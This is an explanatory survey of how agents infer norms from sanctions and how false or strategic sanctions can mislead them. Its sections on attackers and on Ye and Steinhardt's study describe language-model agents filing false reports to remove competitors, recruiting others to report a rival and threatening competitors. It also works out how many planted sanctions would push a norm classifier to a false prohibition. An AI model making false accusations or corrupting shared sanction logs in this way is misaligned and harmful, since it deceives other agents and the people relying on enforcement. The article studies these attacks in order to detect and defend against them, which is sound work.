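# False and strategic sanctions: can agents that learn norms from punishment be misled, and how can it be detected?

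## How does an agent learn a norm from sanctions?

Norm inference means working out a group's rules from what its members do and how they react to one another. People do this when they join a new workplace or travel abroad. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies several agents acting in one environment, have built software that does the same. Much of it treats punishment as evidence, so if agents keep punishing a behaviour, the learner infers that the group disapproves of it. An agent can therefore mislead the learner by punishing something nobody else minds, reporting a punishment that never took place, or not punishing what the rest of the group would. How far it can mislead the learner depends on how the learner infers norms from punishments.

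### Norms, sanctions and the sanction log

A norm is a shared standard that divides behaviour in a group into approved and disapproved. It need not benefit anyone. Groups enforce rules against theft, but also rules about hats and greetings, which some researchers call "silly rules" because breaking them harms nobody. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of norm learning for language-model agents, adds that observable sanctions, not physical constraints, back a norm. In its simulated shops and cafés, an agent can leave by the forbidden door and meets disapproval only afterwards, so it cannot learn the norm by studying only which moves are possible.

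A sanction is an act by which one agent shows disapproval of another's behaviour, and it usually leaves the sanctioned agent worse off. Examples include a driver honking, a customer leaving a one-star review, and a group no longer answering someone's messages. A sanctioning opportunity is an occasion on which one agent could sanction another, whether or not it does. Opportunities matter because the absence of a sanction is also evidence. Fifty honks at drivers who merge late are evidence of a norm if sixty drivers merged late within earshot, but very weak evidence if ten thousand did. The learner infers the norm from the sanction log, which is the record of sanctioning opportunities and their outcomes.

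Agents can learn from sanctions without knowing one another's rewards, the numerical scores that their training maximises. Many algorithms that get self-interested learning agents to cooperate require that knowledge, and *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why this is often unworkable. Designers may want to change a reward function without disrupting everyone else's systems. The function may be proprietary or rely on personal data. People who share the environment, such as human drivers, have no reward signal to publish. A sanction such as a honk is public whatever the driver's motives, and human drivers and self-driving cars can both produce and hear it.

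In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, a short early account of their method, Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015) explain that a newcomer does not simply ask what the norms are because malicious agents could lie about them. This is a sound reason, but an agent willing to lie about a norm may also be willing to punish falsely, so learning from sanctions mostly changes the form of the deception rather than removing the risk.

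*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), by Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi, distinguishes experiential techniques, in which an agent learns from sanctions on its own actions, from observational ones, in which it watches what happens to others before it acts. An agent that learns by observation does not have to break a rule to discover it, but it is exposed to sanctions that other agents have staged between themselves.

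### The Classifier Norm Model

Vinitsky and colleagues built the Classifier Norm Model, the best-known learner of the observational kind. It is designed for groups of agents that learn by reinforcement, meaning trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They tested it in two simulated games. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour. But agents prefer different colours, since half get double reward from red berries and half from green, and all of them do better in the short run by eating while others plant. The other game, a version of Clean Up, poses the same two problems with kinds of pollution in place of berries. In both games, agents can "zap" one another with a short-range beam. A zap freezes its target for 25 time steps and leaves a mark.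 A second zap while the mark lasts removes the target for another 25 steps and subtracts 10 points from its reward.

The learner's raw material is a public log. At every step, Vinitsky and colleagues give each agent a list of all sanctioning opportunities in the previous step, with one entry of the form

$$(i,\; j,\; c,\; z)$$

for each. Here $i$ is the agent that could have sanctioned, $j$ is the potential target, $c$ is the context and $z$ is the outcome. An opportunity exists when $j$ stands within range of $i$'s beam and the beam is ready to fire. The outcome $z$ is 1 if $i$ zapped $j$, which counts as disapproval, and 0 if it did not, which counts as approval. The context is what $i$ saw just before deciding. A single image suffices because agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and tend to turn grey when they eat, so their recent conduct is visible on them. Vinitsky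 and colleagues compare it to meeting a child with chocolate all over its face: nobody needs to have seen the theft. They suggest thinking of the log either as gossip or, for machines, as a shared database to which all cars on a road can write.

Each agent then trains its own classifier on this log. The classifier is a neural network $\Psi_\phi$ that takes a context $c$ and returns a probability that the group would sanction in it. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ to minimise the binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of the gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, over the $M$ opportunities in the log:

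$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)} \left[-z\log \Psi_\phi(c) - (1-z)\log\left(1-\Psi_\phi(c)\right)\right]$$

The loss is small when the classifier gave a high probability to what happened, whether that was a zap or no zap. The log is the classifier's only source of information about right and wrong, so as far as the agent can know, a behaviour is a transgression if the group has sanctioned similar behaviour before.

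Vinitsky and colleagues train the classifier so that the rare zaps carry as much total weight as the common non-zaps. They sample up to 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps from each batch of experience and average the loss separately within each group. A well-trained classifier therefore exceeds 0.5 wherever agents zap more often than their average over all contexts. In a group that zaps on 10% of all opportunities, a behaviour that draws zaps on 30% of its own opportunities counts as disapproved. A classifier that minimised this loss on the raw log would instead reproduce the actual rate of zapping in each context, and would put a behaviour above 0.5 only if agents zapped it more often than not.

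The classifier affects behaviour through an extra reward that the agent generates for itself:

- If the agent zaps in a context where its classifier gives at least 0.5, it receives a bonus $+\alpha$.
- If it zaps where the classifier gives less than 0.5, it receives a penalty $-\beta$.
- If it does not zap, it receives nothing either way.

In the main experiments the penalty was twice the bonus, so agents learn to punish what the group punishes. They learn to comply simply because being zapped loses them berries and points. The two processes reinforce each other. An early accidental imbalance in who gets zapped trains the classifiers, which lead agents to zap in the same way, and those zaps enter the log. Over 20 training runs of Allelopathic Harvest, groups with the model on average devoted more than half the field to a single colour and earned more than groups without it, although the colour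 was sometimes blue, which no agent preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, because a behaviour that punishment has suppressed no longer supplies examples and the network may forget it.

The outcome $z$ is 1 for every zap, whatever the reason for it. But agents in these games can also gain from zapping, because a frozen rival cannot reach a berry they both want. A zap fired out of greed is therefore recorded as disapproval, just like a zap at a free-rider. Vinitsky and colleagues know this, and they suspect that the first pattern their classifiers learn may be something like zapping whoever could compete for a visible berry. They defend the simplification by comparing zaps to car horns. Drivers honk to warn as well as to rebuke, other drivers usually work out the meaning from context, and the overall pattern of honking changes how people drive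 even where no rebuke was intended. This is a fair description of how norms can arise, but it is less reassuring for a learner trying to identify which norm the group really holds, because the model's only context for a zap is the image that came before it.

The other feature is that the Classifier Norm Model discards the sanctioner's identity. Every log entry records who the sanctioner was, but the loss uses only $c$ and $z$. Unless the image reveals the sanctioner, one agent that zaps fifty times moves the classifier exactly as far as fifty agents that each zap once. An agent with an unusual habit of punishing, or a deliberate plan, therefore has more influence the more often it punishes. The log already contains the information needed to notice such an agent.

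### Bayesian norm inference

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each candidate norm and revises it after every observation, according to how much more or less likely that observation is if the norm exists than if it does not. Suppose, for example, that a learner wants to know whether a group has a norm against some act X, and initially gives the norm a probability of 10%. If the norm exists, other agents sanction X on 30% of opportunities, since they often fail to notice it or do not bother. If the norm does not exist, they still sanction X on 5% of opportunities, by mistake or out of private irritation.

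It is convenient to work with odds, the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it does not. The starting odds are 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. A sanction is six times as likely under the norm as without it (0.30/0.05), so each sanction multiplies the odds by 6. An opportunity that passes without a sanction is somewhat less likely under the norm (0.70/0.95), so each of those multiplies the odds by about 0.74. With six sanctions in 20 opportunities the final odds are

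$$\frac{1}{9}\times 6^{6}\times\left(\frac{0.70}{0.95}\right)^{14}\approx 72,$$

which is a probability of about 99%. With one sanction in 20, the same calculation gives about 0.2%, well below where the learner began. The counts in between give the following.

| Sanctions in 20 opportunities | Probability that the norm exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 52% |
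| 5 | 90% |
| 6 | 99% |

Almost all the change in the learner's belief happens between two and five sanctions. The calculation also assumes that the learner knows both rates correctly and the opportunities are independent, so six sanctions from one agent count the same as one from each of six agents.

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, is the full version of the work announced in the short account. It presents a fuller model of this type and is the source of the type's main components. Agents move through a graph whose nodes are states of the world and whose edges are actions. Candidate norms are simple rules about routes: never visit a given node, always visit it eventually, or never go there directly after some other node. The learner watches agents travel and notes the points at which somebody signals disapproval. For each candidate norm,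 it tracks the odds of that norm against the hypothesis that there are no norms.

Three probabilities connect norms to signals. Violations come to somebody's attention with probability $p_{obs}$. An agent that notices a violation sanctions it with probability $p_{sanc}$. And at any step, norm or no norm, there is a small probability $p_{pun}$ of a punishment that has nothing to do with a norm, which Cranefield and colleagues attribute to malice or to the sanctioner's personal values. At a step that would violate the candidate norm, the probability of a signal is then

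$$p_{pun} + (1-p_{pun})\,p_{obs}\,p_{sanc},$$

and at any other step it is just $p_{pun}$. The invented case above fits this scheme: set $p_{pun}$ to 5%, let the group notice and sanction about 26% of violations, and the first expression comes to 30%.

Cranefield and colleagues allow for false sanctions only as background noise, with $p_{pun}$ fixed for the whole population. Their learner cannot tell a normative sanction from any other punishment, and it does not take into account who sent the signal, though they plan to weight sanctioners by trust in future work. Their experiments also used optimistic values, with $p_{pun}$ at 1% and the other two probabilities at 99%. Because these values assume that sanctions are very reliable, a single signal at the right place multiplies the odds of a norm by about 98, and a single missing signal divides them by about 50.

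This method learns from the routes agents take as well as from sanctions. The learner knows which routes lead to an agent's goal, and it computes how likely the observed route would be if the agent complied with the candidate norm at the usual rate and otherwise chose freely. If travellers keep taking one of several equally good routes, the odds of norms against the others rise even if nobody is punished. On random graphs of 35 nodes, with agents breaking the norms 30% of the time, the learner recognised about 85% of the permitted routes as permitted after 20 observed journeys, and about 67% of the routes it judged permitted really were. After the same number of journeys, two earlier methods, one relying on sanctions and the other on plans, scored close to zero on both measures because they inferred far too many prohibitions. Cranefield and colleagues concede that their choice of norms may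 have favoured their own method.

The separate effect of sanctions is not entirely clear. When violations were common, adding sanctions to the evidence made the learner's choices more compliant, but it also made the learner rule out more permitted routes. Cranefield and colleagues name non-normative punishment as a possible cause. If they are right, one stray punishment in a hundred steps was enough to produce some false prohibitions. In their conclusion, however, they state the opposite, that sanctions help the learner recognise more of the permitted routes.

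People also seem to weigh conduct and enforcement together. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 American participants short scenes. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table in a restaurant with a tray-return station, and an onlooker may or may not speak up. Seeing the diner leave the tray lowered participants' belief that a tray-return norm existed, and the belief rose again if the onlooker then asked the diner to take it back. Models that allowed for both a norm and personal desires matched these judgements closely, and a model with norms alone did much worse (a correlation of 0.38 in the tray scene, against at least 0.94 for the full models). In the full models, the onlooker may speak up because of the norm or just because they want the tray gone. The experiment was small and its norms were already somewhat familiar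 to participants, but it suggests that people consider motives other than a norm when they interpret a reprimand.

It is possible to leave sanctions out altogether. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, infer norms only from the way agents comply with them or violate them. Let $N$ be a set of norms, $h$ the history so far, $s$ the present state and $a_{-i}$ the actions of everyone except the learner $i$. After each step the learner updates by

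$$P_i^{t+1}(N \mid h,s,a_{-i}) \;\propto\; \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid h,s,N)\;P_i^{t}(N).$$

The learner's new belief in a set of norms $N$ is proportional to its old belief times the probability that the others would have acted as they did if $N$ held. To find that probability, the learner uses planning to work out how valuable each action would be to an agent that pursues its own reward and incurs a penalty for breaking the norms in $N$. It then assumes that agents choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For example, an agent that walks around a neighbour's apple trees is taking a longer route than necessary, which is unlikely unless a norm forbids entering, so the detour raises the probability of that norm. There are far too many sets of norms to check one by one, so Oldenburg and Tan update the belief in each norm separately, as if it were the only one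 in force.

The rule needs a model of what the other agents know. Oldenburg and Tan use the simplest one, in which the learner assumes that all the others know the same set of norms with certainty and plan accordingly. They point out that this may well be false, since the others may be newcomers who are guessing too. The assumption makes learning faster because the learner can pool observations from everyone without working out what each agent believes about the rules. In their tests, the learner picked up most of five norms from three experienced agents within 300 steps, while earlier methods without explicit rules had needed millions.

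The learner also adopted many norms that were not in force. Five of the 68 candidate norms were real, and by the end the learner had adopted about 83% of these on average, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real. Some of the false norms were near-duplicates of real ones. Others arose by coincidence. For example, because the agents kept the river clean, nobody ever moved about while it was very dirty, and the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden. Sanctions could help here, since nobody would have punished an agent for walking beside a dirty river. Oldenburg and Tan note that sanctions provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to obey it, and their framework could include sanctions. A learner without a record of sanctions cannot be misled by a false one, but it assumes that every act comes from a well-informed member of the group, so an agent can mislead it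 by behaving strangely on purpose.

### Sanctions in a language model's context

The learners described so far compute a norm explicitly, as a classifier or a table of probabilities. A language model can respond to sanctions without any such component, because its output depends on the text it is given. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of human norms on this fact. It models a person as an actor that retrieves relevant memories, places them in a prompt with the current situation, and continues the text with what such a person would do next. In the paper's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana, and her memory contains the sentence that she likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also has a memory that eating apples is forbidden, that continuation becomes less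 probable, both in this scene and in any other where apples bring the memory back.

Leibo and colleagues define an actor as sensitive to a sanction if adding memories of one person performing an act and another sanctioning it makes the actor less likely to perform that act in a similar context. The actor needs no reward signal and need not have been the target of the sanction. For example, if you remark to a friend that the prime minister's conduct was inappropriate, your friend's idea of what prime ministers may do changes slightly, even though the prime minister feels nothing. The actor has also learned from its culture that such a remark counts as disapproval. In the Classifier Norm Model, by contrast, a zap hurts its target directly, and the designers have fixed its meaning in advance.

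This arrangement differs from the Classifier Norm Model in two ways that matter for a learner under attack. First, the memory includes who did the sanctioning, so the model has that information when it acts, whether or not it uses it. Second, a sanction is defined only by its effect on later behaviour, so a mistaken sanction, or an invented one that reaches the actor as gossip, counts as fully as a sincere one. An earlier version of the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), adds that observing sanctions makes an actor more likely to enforce the norm as well as comply with it, so one false sanction could lead to sincere ones later.

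Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers pick up existing norms by watching sanctions. Recent experiments suggest that current language models do this poorly. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small language model in a group of other models that were debating exam questions. The group shared its reasoning only with models that followed a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. It replied "No response" to any other model, which, like many human sanctions, left the offender to work out what it had done wrong. Giving the newcomer a memory of the last ten debates was not enough for it to learn the rule, even when it ran on a frontier model. Its compliance improved when Wynn and colleagues added a component solely to work out the rule and edit the newcomer's messages to fit. But when the group members also had harmless verbal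 habits, newcomers copied those along with the rule. One newcomer concluded that every message must contain four special markers, though the group enforced only one of them. Showing the model examples of its own rejected messages reduced this copying but did not end it.

Li and colleagues found a related weakness in language models tested in NormGym. A newcomer spends 200 steps among five to nine other agents on a small map, where a red cross appears for one step over anyone who breaks the hidden norm. It then has to complete errands on familiar and unfamiliar maps without breaking that norm. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the strongest managed this in 55.3% of episodes. The models sometimes corrected themselves after receiving a cross, but they made little use of crosses over other agents, and further training barely helped with that. Sanctions staged between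 other agents to deceive such a model may therefore affect it less, at present, than sanctions aimed at the model itself, though Li and colleagues did not test this. In NormGym, a cross follows every violation and never appears without one. The refusals in Wynn and colleagues' debates follow the rule just as strictly, so the models in both experiments misread groups whose sanctions were all honest.

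## What makes a sanction false, and do agents issue false ones?

A sanction is false if the sanctioner punishes behaviour without believing that the group disapproves of it. If a driver honks at a cyclist in the bus lane because he wrongly thinks cyclists have to keep out of it, he has made a mistake, but his sanction isn't false. It would be false if he knew that cyclists may use the lane and honked to frighten one out of his way. The sanction log would record the same kind of entry in both cases.

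One could instead call a sanction false whenever the group does not disapprove of the behaviour, whatever the sanctioner believed. Experimenters often use a test like this because they can check it against a list of norms, whereas they cannot look up what the sanctioner believed. But this test does not distinguish a confused newcomer from a saboteur. The newcomer will probably stop once corrected, and the errors of many newcomers may average out as the log grows, while a saboteur can adapt its plan to whatever the learner does.

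### Hard cases

| Case | Is the sanction false? | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | A sanction on behaviour that others leave alone |
| Sanction for private gain | Only if the sanctioner thinks the group does not mind the behaviour | A sanction, with no motive attached |
| Sanction meant to plant a norm | Yes | Repeated sanctions on one behaviour, from few sources |
| Withheld sanction | There is no sanction, but the silence can mislead | An opportunity that passed without a sanction |
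| Fabricated report | There is no sanction, only a false report of one | An entry like any other, if the learner relies on reports |
| Minority campaigning for a new norm | Yes, although the disapproval is sincere | The same as for a planted norm, often with a reason given |

An agent can be honestly mistaken about what happened or about what the norm is. If it misperceives what happened, it will sanction unrelated innocent acts, which a learner with enough data can treat as noise. If it has the norm wrong, it will sanction the same harmless act whenever it sees it, just as an agent trying to plant a norm would. The learner cannot distinguish these two agents from their early sanctions, but it may be able to later, since a mistaken agent has little reason to persist once it notices that nobody else joins in.

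A sanction issued for private gain need not be false. When a shopkeeper denounces a rival for cheating customers on weight, the shopkeeper profits, but customers really do object to being cheated, so a learner that believes the denunciation learns a true norm. The sanction is false if the shopkeeper denounces the rival for something he knows nobody minds. The log entry is the same in both cases unless it also records who stood to gain, which some learners can take into account (a later section covers these learners).

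When an agent sanctions others to plant a norm, the learner's best evidence against that norm is how everyone else behaves. Other agents keep doing the supposedly forbidden thing and don't punish it when they could. This evidence weakens if the false sanctions start to work. In Vinitsky and colleagues' model, for example, agents earn a bonus for zapping whatever their classifiers predict the group would zap, so they may soon start zapping the behaviour too. Their zaps are sincere, and the behaviour becomes rarer as agents try to avoid being zapped.

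Withheld sanctions are the hardest to prove, because an agent that deliberately stays silent looks like one that wasn't paying attention. Their effect depends on how reliable the learner assumes sanctions to be. In the previous section's worked example, an attacker would have to let about six violations pass to cancel one honest sanction. With the much more optimistic rates in Cranefield and colleagues' experiments, one withheld sanction would undo most of the effect of an honest one.

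A fabricated report is easier to check than a false sanction. The report describes something that didn't happen, so witnesses, recordings or the accused may contradict it. A false sanction did happen, and every honest witness will confirm that it did. Asking for corroboration therefore does almost nothing against false sanctions staged in public, although it helps against false reports.

A definition of falsity based on what a learner would come to believe counts some sincere sanctions as false. Suppose a few residents campaign against Sunday leaf blowing by scolding neighbours who do it, knowing that most of the street does not care. They mean what they say, but their scolding is false in this sense because it would mislead a learner about what the street disapproves of today. If falsity depended instead on the sanctioner's own disapproval, the campaigners would count as honest, and people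 who enforce a norm they privately reject would count as false, even though their sanctions accurately show what the group punishes. The belief-based definition suits a learner better, as long as "false" is not taken to mean "wicked". However, a defence that suppressed every false sanction would also stop a group from changing its norms through protest.

Campaigners are easier to recognise than saboteurs because they want to persuade others, so they tend to explain themselves. A language model can distinguish "we don't do that here" from "people ought to stop doing that", but a classifier can't if its only input is whether a zap occurred.

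### What an attacker needs and what it may want

In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, an attacker has to get close to its target to zap it, which limits how many entries it can add to the log, but it may not need many. Suppose the group zaps on 10% of all opportunities, and the log holds 200 opportunities involving some harmless behaviour that makes up only a small part of the log. An attacker that had 30 of those opportunities could zap every time and raise the rate for that behaviour to 15%. Because Vinitsky and colleagues give zaps and non-zaps equal total weight in training, a well-trained classifier would then score the behaviour above 0.5, even though the other agents never zapped it in their 170 opportunities. A classifier trained on the raw log would need more than 100 zaps to give a score that high.

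The sanctions also have to reach the learner. The public log in those games makes them visible, whereas in NormGym the learner has to be looking when the red cross appears. The attacker must also be able to bear any fee, risk of retaliation, or penalty if somebody exposes the sanction as false. Systems that hide the identity of sanctioners remove most of the risk of retaliation.

An attacker's method depends on whether it wants to create a norm or hide one. A firm whose delivery robots never stop on the pavement would gain if its competitors' robots came to believe that the neighbourhood objects to stopping there. Another attacker may want to hide a norm so that it can keep doing something the group dislikes. Withholding its own sanctions hides the norm only in proportion to its share of the opportunities to sanction, because the rest of the group goes on sanctioning. If the learner infers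 norms from compliance, the attacker can also hide a norm by breaking it often and in plain view. Oldenburg and Tan, for example, count a norm as in force if the agents, taken together, comply with it at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the time, where $\epsilon$ is a small rate of violation that the learner expects anyway. Enough visible violations by one agent can bring compliance below that level.

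An attacker may also just want the group to punish a rival, without caring what anybody believes about the norm in general. If the norms are already known, it accuses the rival of breaking one. These accusations corrupt the log for any learner that reads it, even if the attacker doesn't intend this.

### False reports among language-model agents

The best evidence that artificial agents will attack in this last way, by turning punishment on rivals, comes from Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. They placed language-model agents in three simulated environments where the agents compete for reward and can report one another for breaking norms:

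- In the social-media setting, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product. Every round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms come from Meta's advertising rules.
- In the chatbot setting, 16 to 64 agents meet in random pairs and answer the same user request. Five simulated users pick the better answer, and the winner gets a reward of 1. The norms come from OpenAI's usage policies.
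- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake with 3,000 fish, and each may take up to 100 per round. The stock regrows, but if it falls below 100 the fishery closes for everyone. The norms come from a United Nations code on responsible fishing.

Simulations ran for 15 rounds, with eight random seeds per setting. Every agent's prompt stated the norms and described reporting as a shared responsibility. In each round, an agent could report as many others as it liked, once each, with a reason. Ye and Steinhardt began with a deliberately naive rule: a single report immediately removed its target, who then earned nothing for the rest of the run. Reporting carried no penalty. The other agents saw a list of those removed, but not who had reported them.

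Half the agents in each run were badly behaved. In the main version, Ye and Steinhardt finetuned (further trained) a Qwen3 model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. These examples were unrelated to advertising, fishing or reports, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The good agents were copies finetuned on good advice and secure code, so the two groups differed in what they had learned, not in how much extra training they had received. In other versions, prompts produced the bad behaviour. One prompt told agents to win at all costs, another hinted that they might use the enforcement system to get rid of competitors, and the most direct told them to file reports to do so.

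The finetuned bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones in all three environments. In the social-media and chatbot settings they also filed a much larger share of false reports, and the naive rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery their reports were mostly accurate, and the rule worked roughly as intended.

Ye and Steinhardt attribute the contrast to what an agent gains by reporting. Every advertiser is an equal obstacle, whether or not it obeys the rules, so an agent benefits from removing any of them. In the fishery, agents that overfish threaten everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent gains most by reporting them. In the transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt sampled to validate their measurements, their automated judge flagged about 55% of the fishery agents and 56% of the chatbot agents. This is evidence against the simpler explanation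 that more agents break the norms in the fishery, which would make a random accusation more likely to be right. But the fishery may also make accurate reporting easier, because every agent sees everyone else's catch as a number.

Ye and Steinhardt measure how well a rule works by plotting the share of norm-breakers it has removed against the share of compliant agents it has removed. They divide the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. The naive rule scored as follows.

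| Bad agents | Social media | Chatbot | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on harmful data | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Prompted to win at all costs | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| Also given a hint about removing competitors | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Also told outright to use reports for this | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Agents with the blunt prompt made the rule worse than chance in every setting. The agents that Ye and Steinhardt prompted only to win filed relatively few false reports as advertisers and chatbots. They matched the finetuned agents in those roles only when the prompt hinted at false reporting. In the fishery, the agents prompted only to win filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the finetuned agents adapted to their surroundings, while the prompted ones attacked indiscriminately.

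These reports are false by the external test, since Ye and Steinhardt count a report as false if their judge, a language model, had not flagged the target. The agents' written reasoning gives some evidence of what they believed. Only the bad agents wrote about using reports to eliminate competitors. One planned to report another agent because its post about a loudspeaker might be drawing customers away, and another wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Their reasons did not involve the norm, so these agents were not mistaken about it. A few also sent private messages recruiting others to report a third agent or threatening a competitor with a report. Models do not always write down their reasons, so this behavior was probably more common than the excerpts show. The good agents' false reports look more like honest mistakes.

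The judge itself missed some violations. Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a stronger, more expensive judge, and the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents. The cheaper judge tended to miss violations and seldom invented them, so Ye and Steinhardt describe their violation rates as conservative. Missed violations can also inflate the count of false reports, because an accurate report against an agent that the judge wrongly cleared is counted as false. Among the sampled agents that the cheaper judge cleared, the stronger judge found violations by 13% in the social-media setting and 28% in the chatbot setting. The same error affects reports by good agents, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups, but the absolute number of false reports in the chatbot setting may be too high.

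In pilot runs of the chatbot experiment, the agents seldom thought about reporting, so Ye and Steinhardt added a line to every agent's instructions asking it to consider how to improve its leaderboard standing and whether its last opponent had done anything it should report. Only the bad agents concluded to any great extent that they could report opponents to get ahead, but the line may have suggested the idea by mentioning competition and reporting together. The social-media result is therefore better evidence that agents come up with the idea by themselves.

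Ye and Steinhardt also varied the set-up to see what the abuse depends on. The pattern held when they replaced the Qwen model with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its bad version again filed more false than accurate reports as an advertiser or chatbot, and mostly accurate ones in the fishery. In the social-media setting, neither good nor bad agents filed any reports when trained on 1,000 examples. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, the good agents filed more accurate reports and the bad agents more false ones. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the lack of reports at 1,000 examples to undertraining, which is a little odd given that they started from a model that could already follow instructions. Neither the number of agents nor the number of competitors' posts that each advertiser could see made a clear difference. The experiments do not settle whether this is because false reporting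 benefits agents whenever the rules allow it or because these models are not sophisticated enough to adjust to the level of competition.

The prompt stated all the norms, so no agent in these simulations had to infer one. The study therefore shows that false accusations arise among competing agents, including agents that nobody trained or told to make them, but it does not show that a norm learner was deceived. In the social-media and chatbot settings, the naive rule was almost as likely to remove a compliant agent as a violator, so a newcomer trying to infer the norms from the list of removals would have learned almost nothing from each one. In Bayesian terms, each removal would multiply the odds of the true norm by a number close to 1. The false reports would obscure the real norm without suggesting a different one, unless the bad agents tended to pick targets of one kind. If they mainly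 reported the most popular advertisers, for example, a newcomer might conclude that the group disapproves of popular posts.

Ye and Steinhardt also test rules that check reports and track each reporter's accuracy. A later section covers these rules with the other defences.

### Punishment of cooperators among people

People also punish behaviour that benefits the group. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the same experiment run with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Participants played in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group earned most if everyone contributed everything, but each individual earned most by keeping everything. After seeing the contributions, members could pay one token to remove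 three of another member's tokens, up to ten times per target. They did not learn who had punished them. Each group played ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

Participants in every city punished free-riders, meaning members who contributed less than the punisher. In every city some also punished members who had contributed as much as the punisher or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Groups in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham did very little of this, while groups in Muscat and Athens did the most. In some cities participants punished generous members as harshly as free-riders. Punishment of free-riders varied much less between cities than antisocial punishment did.

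Only some of this punishment is false. Herrmann and colleagues think that revenge is the most likely motive in most places, since participants who had been punished in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next, presumably because they guessed that high contributors had punished them. Someone who punishes in revenge does not believe that the group objects to generosity, so the sanction is false. A sanction meant to put the punisher ahead of the others is false for the same reason. But some participants may have punished a member who gave the same amount as they did because they hoped to get everyone to give more. Others may have felt that nobody should stand out, and if they thought the rest of the group agreed, their sanctions were sincere. Antisocial punishment also includes cases where a participant who contributed nothing punished another who contributed nothing.

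Whatever the motives, cooperation was much lower where there was more antisocial punishment. Average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston, and the rank correlation between a city's antisocial punishment and its contributions was −0.90. Across 273 groups, contributions were 1.3 to 2.2 tokens lower for each additional point of antisocial punishment, depending on whether the analysis allowed for differences between cities, but only about 0.5 tokens higher for each additional point of punishment for free-riders. In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish brought no significant gain in cooperation.

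Honest punishment also worked less well where antisocial punishment was common. In those cities, punished free-riders raised their contributions by less (a rank correlation of −0.87). They may have seen that contributing more would not keep them safe, or they may have felt no shame, and Herrmann and colleagues cannot say which. We would expect a norm learner to respond in the first way, because a log in which generous and selfish members are punished alike contains little evidence of a norm of generosity. The learner might be right that some of these groups had no norm of contributing, since antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging and where the rule of law was weaker. A learner that sees only sanctions cannot easily distinguish a group with a norm and many false sanctioners from a group with no norm.

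### Sanctions on a live platform

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. It gives some idea of how agents treat one another outside the laboratory. Several research groups have looked for norm enforcement there and reached opposite conclusions.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments and found that posts containing instructions drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts did. They counted a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run" or "should", and a reply as cautionary enforcement if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". A post that tells agents to run something is more likely to be about a risky subject, so some of these replies may be discussing that subject rather than sanctioning the post.

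Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents through a flood of machine-readable posts for minting a crypto token. These posts made up 96% of everything posted on 9 February. In communities that had nothing to do with crypto, they found 886 posts discussing the flood, of which 305 were complaints. Half of the unaffected communities that discussed the flood also complained about it. The complaints look like genuine disapproval of a recognisable behaviour, but they were general grumbling that penalised no particular offender. They were also rare, with about 2,000 of the nearly 600,000 minting posts for every complaint.

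Other researchers found that agents hardly used the means of enforcement available to them. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 6.7 million comments and found that only 1,084 had received a downvote. Agents seldom voted at all, but comments with upvotes still outnumbered those with downvotes by roughly 170 to 1. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit. Moltbook agents did challenge one another. In the philosophy community, 171 of 1,520 replies to other comments disputed what an agent had written or how it had written it. But on average across the five communities, the challenged author returned to the discussion in only 1.2% of cases, against 40.9% on Reddit. The few agents that returned often made a proper correction, and Zhang and colleagues blame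 the platform's design more than the models' ability.

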